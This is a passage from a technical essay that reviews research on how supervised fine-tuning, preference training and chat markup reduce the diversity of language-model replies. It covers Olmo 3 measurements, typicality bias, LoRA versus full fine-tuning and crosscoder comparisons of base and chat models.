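DPO removed far less diversity from Think than from Instruct, probably because earlier training had left Think with little. The share each stage removes therefore depends on the stages before it, and Think's 4% doesn't mean DPO would have little effect on a more varied model.

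The averages are also misleading for conversation. In the Instruct line, DPO's largest effects were on predicting what code does, summarising news, answering questions about common misconceptions and solving maths problems. The four tasks closest to ordinary chat look different:

| Prompts | Think, fine-tuning | Think, DPO | Instruct, fine-tuning | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | −47 | −15 |
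| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Conversations about values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Difficult requests from users (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |

On these prompts, most of the loss of variety came with supervised fine-tuning in both model lines. This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning on example replies is enough to make a chat model's answers alike, without preference training.

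The two lines aren't independent, however, because Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's 38% loss therefore combines the effects of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The second round increased diversity on 13 of the 15 tasks, and the median recovery was 40% of what the first round had removed. So supervised fine-tuning can also make replies more varied.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this conclusion. It compares the diversity of models' outputs with the diversity of the data they should imitate. The outputs were too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning could bring either kind closer to the diversity of the data. We would expect this if training on likelihood copies the proportions in the data, as it did in the failed-exam example.

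Other studies disagree about whether supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures diversity by how hard each further reply is for a language model to predict from the earlier ones. For OLMo 2 7B, diversity fell after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning. But according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In one test after preference training, replies to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions. Both results could be right if the effect of supervised fine-tuning depends mainly on how varied its data are.

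RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm, because these models also changed less than the finished Think and Instruct models. A judge model preferred RL-Zero stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct. On the general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero versions lost about half of the base model's diversity, including the version whose answers the judge preferred most often. The 93% is also poor evidence about training on people's preferences, because most of RL-Zero's rewards were for getting something right.

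### Two teachers or many

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of variety to the replies it was trained on. Two related models wrote all of them, so the data covered only a narrow range of ways to answer. The researchers advise developers who want varied output to collect replies from several models with different training.

The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning, added calls to software and came after the Think data. A cleaner test would train copies of one base model on the same prompts and change only how many models wrote the replies. The comparison also covers only one family of models at one fairly small size. The two lines finished with similar diversity, 38% and 34% of the base model's, so the broader data seem to have delayed the loss more than they reduced it.

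Models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had already gone through preference training or reinforcement learning when they generated replies for Olmo 3. Some of what Olmo 3 lost in supervised fine-tuning may therefore be due to these later stages of the other models' training.

The researchers also tested whether the written-out reasoning made Think's answers alike, by forcing the Think models to answer without it. They report that this didn't restore diversity on any task. Their figures for most tasks are consistent with this, which suggests that the narrowing is in the weights. But the diversity scores for summaries roughly doubled. For summaries of Reddit posts, diversity of meaning rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of this variety was probably mistakes.

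### Varied wording and similar meaning

Average diversity of meaning across the tasks fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The 16 replies amounted to about 3.4 different replies before the later training and 1.8 after it. Diversity of wording, however, was higher in both finished models than in the base model on ten tasks and lower on five, four of which were maths or code.

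The contrast is greatest in stories. Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven different ones, and Think's to fewer than three. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express much the same content in varied words.

The rise in wording diversity is probably exaggerated. The measure pools all 16 stories, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the score just as a phrase shared between stories does. Base models often repeat themselves within a text at low temperatures, and raising the temperature to 1 increased the base model's score from 0.23 to 0.36. Some of the increase may therefore come only from Think repeating itself less within each story.

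Even with this correction, the result is hard to reconcile with a store of whole replies, which would have made the wording more uniform along with the meaning. The result also fits the finding that repeated replies from other chat models overlapped a lot in meaning but little in wording. Karouzos and colleagues, however, followed one model through its training, so they could see the two measures diverge.

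### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

A model's answers can become less varied because the model has improved. A base model can get a maths problem wrong in many ways, and training that removes these mistakes will make its answers more alike. To separate this effect from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones.

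In the study, 83% of the loss of diversity on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, remained among correct replies. The figure was 57% to 64% for maths problems and less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. By this measure, training reduced diversity on HumanEval mostly by removing bad code, and on IFEval mostly by making acceptable replies more alike.

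The HumanEval figure is unreliable because the base model produced a working program for only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%), even with 16 tries at each. Its score for correct programs comes from those problems, which were presumably the easiest, whereas the trained models' scores come from nearly the whole set.

The maths results show more clearly how alike the answers became. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56% of the time. Taking the most common of its 16 answers raised this to 80%, because its mistakes differed. Think was right about 93% of the time, and the same procedure added only 0.4 points.

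No one can make the same split for most conversation, because so many replies are acceptable. "I'm sorry to hear that" and "That's rough" are both acceptable replies to someone who failed an exam, and so are most of the alternatives a base model might produce in a conversational style. Of these results, the IFEval one is the closest to chat, and it suggests that much of the narrowing there does not come from removing errors.

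### The case for preference training

The main argument for preference training as the cause is about people's taste. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to research in psychology showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare replies have this taste, even a perfect training method will teach the model to give conventional answers. Zhang and colleagues call the taste "typicality bias" and write the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as:

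r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and p_base is the probability that a base model gives the reply, used as a proxy for how typical the reply is. α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good replies gets the higher reward.

They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, and checked whether raters found the more probable reply more helpful. Using probabilities from two base models, they estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. When the difference in probability increased by one standard deviation, the odds that raters would prefer the more probable reply rose by 42% to 47%.

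Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. With the biased reward, the best possible model under this penalty is:

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good replies, this has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a model has five equally good ways to open its reply to news of a failed exam. It uses "I'm sorry to hear that" 60% of the time and each of the four alternatives 10% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and training squares these probabilities. After rescaling to sum to 100%, the common opening has 90% and each alternative has 2.5%.

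The derivation is sound, but the measured bias may be too weak to do this. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole reply, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token, so α must be divided by the number of tokens in the reply. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, a common setting, γ would be about 1.29 for a joke of 20 tokens and only 1.03 for a reply of 200. Typicality bias would then noticeably narrow the choice of jokes but hardly affect long answers.

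The raters may also have preferred some replies because they were clearer. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in four datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. These pairs weren't matched for quality, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset, so this result adds little to the evidence about human taste.

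The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the base model. Developers normally start it from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the replies that preference training makes more likely may be ones that supervised fine-tuning had already made common.

### Asking for several replies at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no training. When they asked a chat model five times for a joke about coffee, it gave the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. They then asked for five jokes in a single reply, each with its probability. The jokes included one about a latte that went to therapy because it had too much foam to deal with.

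Asking the model for a list of responses with probabilities raised the average diversity of meaning from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. But asking for a list without probabilities gave 18.3%, 29.6% and 58.8%, so most of the gain for jokes came from requesting several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the technique did about as well as asking for every answer, or somewhat worse.

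The same weights could produce the other jokes when prompted differently. In a test that compared a model with its base version, verbalized sampling recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The model in this case repeats one joke word for word because the usual request strongly favours it, not because the model has a single stored joke.

Changing the temperature may not be enough to reveal the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on tasks where they should have chosen evenly among several options. The models gave the same option more than 94% of the time, although they could describe the even distribution correctly. In some cases the favoured option's raw score was over 14 points higher, which makes it more than a million times as probable. Even at a temperature of 2, it would be about a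 thousand times as probable. The paper links this to later training to follow instructions, but that covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

### What pretraining contributes

A language model learns many of its patterns in pretraining, including most of the sentence patterns that OLMo overuses, but how often the finished model uses them depends heavily on later training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues this for em dashes. Models from different developers use them at very different rates, and Meta's Llama used none. If the rates came directly from web text, models trained on similar text should have similar rates. The differences point to later training, but not to a particular part of it, because developers differ in their fine-tuning data, preference training and default instructions.

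Some habits are rare in pretraining text as well as in ordinary writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using prompts as plain as "Write a story." More than half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias. In total, 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven such words, such as "Elara" and "clockmaker".

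They then looked for the source in Olmo 3's published training data. The figures are uses per million words:

| Word | The models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in later training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Even in the later training data, fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair of preferred and rejected stories.

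Neither explanation so far fits this well. A model that copied the proportions in its fine-tuning data would rarely write about Elias. Typicality bias should favour text that is already probable under the base model, and neither Elias nor Elara is a common name in web fiction. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that preference training may steer models towards the safest stories, since many others involve copyrighted characters or adult content. They haven't tested this.

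Frequency might still explain more than the table suggests, because the stories in the training data were answers to all sorts of requests. A request for fan fiction about a particular video game, for example, won't produce a story about a lighthouse keeper. The relevant frequency for "Write a story" is how often the words occur in replies to similarly open requests, which Hamilton and Mimno didn't count separately. If such requests were rare and most of the replies featured Elias, a model could learn to write about him from a few hundred examples.

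### How one reward spread goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is easier to trace, because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and training data. After GPT-5.1 came out, the company looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses since the release, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases didn't seem alarming until use of the words rose again with GPT-5.4.

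A second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality. On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The part of the personality's instructions that OpenAI published calls for playful language but doesn't mention goblins, so the instructions alone don't explain why the model mentioned goblins in particular.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher. The reward was for a playful style, and it unintentionally favored metaphors about creatures.

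OpenAI describes both the spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions and a feedback loop in which it used some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This makes it hard to assign the habit to one stage. It seems to have begun with a reward in reinforcement learning, but a later model could learn it from its fine-tuning data. If someone compared saved copies of that later model, as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3, the goblins might appear to come from supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI didn't report training a model without the reward or without the reused outputs, so we don't know how much each contributed.

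Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses dropped when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI could not remove the habit by deleting a single line, as it could have in ELIZA's script, and GPT-5.5 still has to be able to use the word "goblin" in fairy tales and fantasy games.

Removing the reward and filtering the data could only help models that OpenAI had not yet trained. The filtering took some judgement because most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. For GPT-5.5, the only remaining fix was the instruction in Codex. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the references to creatures back.

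## How deep the change goes and what sets the pattern off

Which of the three accounts fits a model best may depend on how the model was fine-tuned. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same base models both by updating all the weights and with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to them. LoRA mainly changed how the models' sentences began, much as the style-selection view predicts. Full fine-tuning changed the replies throughout, and the models often borrowed material from particular training examples, as one would expect if the weights had kept some of those examples.

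The paper's abbreviations can mislead. It uses "SFT", the usual short form of supervised fine-tuning, for full fine-tuning only. Both methods are supervised fine-tuning.

### Measuring the change with KL divergence

Ghosh and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' method of comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model token by token. Besides the rank of each chosen token, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A rank says nothing about the other tokens, or about how far the probability of the chosen one moved, whereas the divergence compares the two models' whole distributions at each position:

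D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

Let P(i) be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives token i, and Q(i) the probability that the base model gives it after the same text. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

Suppose a user reports bad news, and the fine-tuned model gives "I" a probability of 0.8 as the first token of the reply, while the base model gives it 0.1. If we treat all the other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If, after "I'm sorry to", the fine-tuned model gives "hear" a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.95, the divergence is only about 0.02. Averaging such figures over many replies shows where fine-tuning changed the model and by how much.

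### Sentence openings or whole sentences

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 2 base models and datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples. The researchers used a rank of 8 for LoRA.

After LoRA training, the models stayed close to their base versions, and training on more examples barely changed this. Full fine-tuning moved them much further. The larger models moved less under both methods.

The researchers then split every sentence into its first 5% of tokens and the rest. With LoRA, the divergence was high in the first part and fell sharply afterwards. The tokens that changed were mostly words such as "However" and "typically". With full fine-tuning, the divergence was more even, and words of all kinds changed. Lin and colleagues had found the largest changes at the start of a reply, so the LoRA result extends their finding to the start of each sentence.

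Ghosh and colleagues also searched the fine-tuning data for the words that full fine-tuning had changed most, and found about 81% of them. This is weak evidence that the words came from that data, because the 52,000 replies in a dataset such as Alpaca will contain most of the common English words. A similar search for words that hadn't changed might find just as large a share.

Full fine-tuning also taught the models how long a reply should be. LIMA's training replies average about 2,500 tokens, and a model trained on them wrote about 1,160 per reply. After the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the training replies to about 520 tokens, a model trained on the shortened replies wrote about 540. The model trained on the long replies kept writing at length even when it lacked the facts. When asked how the US states got their names, it went through them with sentences of the form "State of … was named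 after …". The repeated sentence resembles a template with two blanks, and the model invented most of what it put in the second. It got Washington right, but derived Idaho from the Idaho potato and Arizona from a Spanish word for the phoenix.

### An answer about the northern lights

One test question asked what causes the northern lights. A Llama 2 model fully fine-tuned on Dolly's roughly 15,000 examples listed places to see them, rewording the reply from a Dolly example about the northern lights. The information was accurate but didn't answer the question. The version fine-tuned with LoRA used what the base model had already learned and gave a correct and useful answer. Alpaca contains nothing about the northern lights, so a model trained on it had no such example to reword.

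A retrieval-based chatbot makes this error when its pool has no entry for the question and it returns the nearest entry instead. The error also follows from Ren and Sutherland's account of learning, in which training on a reply makes that reply more probable after similar prompts, including prompts the reply doesn't answer.

Some of the borrowing was word for word. When asked why humans evolved to believe in God, the Dolly model said that belief helped people create "long distance trading outputs", design better weapons and negotiate with other settlements. A training reply about whether language is our greatest invention contains the same run of 19 words, including "outputs" where the writer presumably meant "outposts". When asked for music to fall asleep to, the model gave advice about bedtime habits and repeated a warning about sedatives from the training data, including its misspelling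 of "benzodiazepines". The frequency of common phrases can't explain sentences like these, so the weights must have kept much of these particular replies.

The model also adapted and combined examples from its fine-tuning data. Asked for a first-person LinkedIn profile template, it gave the career of a real game designer whose short biography is in the data, changing "He is" to "I am". Its answer about the longest and shortest words in English drew on both an example about a long basketball tournament and one about the smallest atom. A program that looked up the closest entry would have returned a single example unchanged.

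To find out how common this was, four people with doctorates in science or engineering marked phrases in the replies that were false or useless to the user. They then looked for the same phrases in the fine-tuning data and judged whether the model had taken them from an example about a similar concept. They traced 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen phrases from the fully fine-tuned models to such an example, but 13.9% of 500 phrases from the LoRA models.

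The paper calls these links causal, which is a stronger claim than its method supports, because nobody removed an example and retrained the model to see whether the mistake disappeared. The average embedding similarity between a test question and its supposed source was only 0.418, so the links depended heavily on the judges' sense of what counts as a similar concept. Their checking was also imperfect. In one case, the model's answer gave Superman's creator as Jim Henson, whom the training data list as a creator of *Sesame Street*. When the judges reworded the question, the answer was Chester Gould, and the paper marks this as correct, although Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster created Superman. Still, if the judges saw connections too readily, that should have raised both percentages, so the gap between 87% and 13.9% is better evidence than the 87% alone.

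The LoRA model stayed close to the base model, but its replies were no less formulaic. It answered the question about music, but six sentences in a row began with "Some people prefer to listen to". So a model can repeat itself heavily even when it borrows little from its fine-tuning data.

### Later tests of LoRA and full fine-tuning

The comparison is weakened because Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* recommends a rate about ten times as high for LoRA, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the rate than full fine-tuning is. The LoRA models may therefore have borrowed less partly because they had learned less from the data.

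In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) tested copying directly by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on scientific papers published after its release. They then generated 1,000 texts from each version and checked them with a plagiarism detector. When the training set contained each paper 20 times, full fine-tuning led to paraphrased copying in more than half of the texts. With LoRA, the rate stayed close to zero at every model size and level of repetition. The LoRA models scored nearly as well on the task as the fully fine-tuned ones, which makes it less likely that LoRA reduces copying only because it learns less.

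The conditions were extreme, however. Training went through the data ten times and so included each of those papers 200 times. The largest GPT-2 also has only 1.5 billion weights. Wang and Li fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on doctors' replies to patients, and fewer than five of its generated texts closely resembled a training example. But they used only LoRA for this, so the direct comparison on a modern chat model is still missing.

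LoRA differs from full fine-tuning in the kind of change it makes to a model, not only in the amount. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which it calls "intruder dimensions", and that full fine-tuning doesn't. LoRA models also forget less of what they learned in pretraining. According to *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that they also learn less from mathematics and code. Results from one method may therefore not hold for the other. The claim that fine-tuning only teaches style seems to fit the LoRA models that Ghosh and colleagues trained, but not their fully fine-tuned models.

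### The same weights with and without chat markup

The prompt affects how much of the change from fine-tuning appears in a reply, however much the weights have changed. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same requests in two forms, one with the usual chat markup and one with only the bare instruction. They sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not change the weights.

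The table shows results for two of the models. Tulu-3-8B-SFT had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had both. For the first six tasks, the score is the average difference in meaning between ten replies to the same prompt. For the last three, it measures how evenly 1,024 replies were spread over different topics, places or titles. Higher scores mean more variety, but the scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

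| Task | Tulu, markup | Tulu, bare | Llama, markup | Llama, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Simple explanations | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Factual questions | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Stories from a prompt | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Short everyday stories | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Story endings | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
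| News | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Travel | 3.87 | 3.73 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Books | 4.45 | 4.83 | 1.49 | 4.03 |

The bare instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons across the five models. The four exceptions are Tulu's travel suggestions and the sentences Llama built from given words, both shown in the table, and the news and book results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Tulu had no preference training, so the effect of markup doesn't depend on such training.

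Markup explains only part of the pattern, since removing it doesn't cancel the differences that training made. On the first six tasks, Tulu with markup gave more varied replies than Llama did without it. The two models differ in several ways, so we can't determine the reason from the table.

For three of the models, Yun and colleagues also tried two formats in between:

- made-up markers in place of the real ones, with the same layout
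- plain text, with the words "user" and "assistant" and no special markers

The made-up markers increased variety only a little. Plain text increased it more, but still gave much less variety than the bare instruction. Unlike an ELIZA rule, which depends on its keyword, the effect therefore doesn't depend on one exact string. Anything that looks like a conversation with an assistant seems to produce part of it. However, the made-up format for Llama kept the word "user", and the one for Qwen kept a sentence describing Qwen as a helpful assistant, so the models still had familiar cues.

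The researchers also tracked the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of replies to 128 instructions, and found it was lower with markup, especially early in the reply. Early words limit what can follow, so a small loss of variety in the opening can make the rest of the replies more alike. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the prompt had markup. Asking for variety in the prompt didn't reliably help. In a test on a smaller Llama model, asking raised the variety score for short everyday stories from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction, and more than halved the score for book recommendations.

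### What the model loses without markup

More varied replies can also be worse ones. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a base model themselves, Llama-3.2-3B, and tested it on six standard benchmarks. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned, with markup | Fine-tuned, bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 |
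| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

The last two columns come from the same weights. Without markup, the fine-tuned model scored closer to the base model on every test than with it, though the difference on MMLU was negligible. It lost its gains in following instructions and doing maths, and recovered most of what it had lost on facts and pronouns. Much of the effect of fine-tuning appeared only when the prompt looked like the training data.

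Some of the extra variety could therefore come from the base model's tendency to go off topic, but another experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the base model on the same data without markup, and prompted it with bare instructions. It scored 31.4% on IFEval and 43.6% on GSM8K, slightly better than the copy trained and prompted with markup. It also gave more varied replies on eight of the nine tasks. Its diversity score was 0.72 compared with 0.50 for factual questions, but only 0.39 compared with 0.38 for story endings.

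A model can follow instructions well without special markers in the prompt, and its replies vary more than they do with the markers. One possible reason is that a bare instruction resembles ordinary text, which the base model has learned to continue in many ways. Special markers are rare in pretraining, so the model has learned few ways to continue them other than the fine-tuning replies.

### How markup can call up a pattern without a stored reply

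During ordinary supervised fine-tuning, every example reply comes right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Prompts about exams, recipes and the sky have little else in common. Each training step therefore changes what the model is likely to write after that marker, and the changes that suit many of the examples add up. These accumulated changes all affect the reply to a new prompt with the same marker, but they have less effect on a prompt without it, which shares less with the training examples.

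The division into styles from the first account makes this concrete. Suppose a fine-tuned model opens 60% of its assistant-style replies to bad news with "I'm sorry to hear that", and 1% of its replies in any other style. With markup, the model gives the assistant style 99% of the probability. With the bare message, which could also be the first line of a story or a forum post, it gives that style 30%:

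With markup: 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.59

Without markup: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.01 ≈ 0.19

The opening becomes three times as common, although the weights are the same and no program looks up a sentence. The marker is evidence about what kind of text comes next. Gopher's dialogue prompt had a similar effect on a base model, but it needed a whole description and a sample conversation.

The same mechanism could also make memorised wording more likely to appear, since the model learned that wording after the marker. This may be why markup helped Barbero and colleagues recover material like OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. We therefore can't tell from markup's effect on variety whether the weights hold any replies, though that effect does show that a sudden switch into a familiar pattern is no evidence of a store.

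### Comparing the insides of a base model and a chat model

Researchers can also look for the change in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A crosscoder is a separate network that describes the activations of both models with one shared list of features. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to a single concept.

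For a given text, the crosscoder works out how active each feature j is, fⱼ, and uses these values to rebuild both models' activations:

base activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping only about 100 features active at a time. Each feature has the same activity in both sums but its own direction, d, for each model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its direction for the base model shrinks towards zero. The researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

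Δ = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two]

A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a score near 1 means only the chat model does. With a chat length of 2 and a base length of 0.1, the score is 0.975.

An earlier type of crosscoder overcounted new features. Its training penalised long directions, which could shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero even when that model used the feature a little. It could also label a feature as exclusive to the chat model when other features represented the same concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues found that most of the features it labelled as exclusive to the chat model weren't. They switched to a type that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length, which largely solved both problems.

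Most of the remaining features detect a kind of situation. Some respond to requests the model should refuse, and others to jokes, false statements by the user or the length of reply the user wants. One responds to questions about personal experience, and its activity reached 57 for "When were you scared?" but only 16 for "When are people scared?" None of the features the paper describes is a sentence or a template with blanks. This fits a model that has learned when to respond in a certain way, though a method that looks for single concepts might well miss stored wording.

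About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on markup tokens. To test whether this matters for the output, the researchers fed the base model's middle-layer activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the normal chat model's. Adding the half of the candidate features that were most specific to chat cut the divergence early in the reply by 50%, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. Using the chat model's activations only at the markup tokens cut the divergence by as much as adding the more specific half, or slightly more.

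Some of those markers come between the user's message and the reply, so the model can already have processed the relevant information in the message by then. If the message contains bad news, for example, a sympathetic opening can become likely before the model produces a word. The divergence between the hybrid without any added features and the chat model was also more than three times as high over nine early tokens as over the whole reply, which agrees with the other evidence that fine-tuning has its largest effect at the beginning.

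The experiment covers only part of the change. Because the hybrid kept the chat model's later layers, the experiment couldn't measure what fine-tuning had done to them. The features explained the start of a reply much better than the rest. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a feature that fine-tuning created from one that already existed but now responds to different text, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning selected old features, as the style-selection view holds, or taught the model new ones.

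### Markup and written-out reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues seem at first to contradict the results on markup. They concluded that the loss of diversity is in the weights and that changes at the time of use can't fix it alone, because suppressing the written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's Think models didn't restore it. But Yun and colleagues got more varied replies by changing the format of the prompt, without changing the weights.

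The two experiments removed different things. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply. That section is itself markup, and the prompt still looks like a conversation with an assistant. If the conversational format sets off the pattern, the pattern should still appear.

The narrowing can be in the weights and still depend on the prompt, because the weights determine a different distribution for every context. The distribution is narrow after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, with or without the reasoning, and usually wider after a bare instruction. Dropping the markup can therefore restore some variety at the time of use, contrary to the claim that nothing can, but it can also weaken the model's ability to follow instructions.

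We still don't know how much of the original variety comes back. Yun and colleagues didn't report diversity scores for the base models, and Karouzos and colleagues didn't report a test of the Think models without chat markup. Giving each saved copy of Olmo 3 instructions without the markup would answer the question, since Karouzos and colleagues have already measured the base model on the same 15 tasks.
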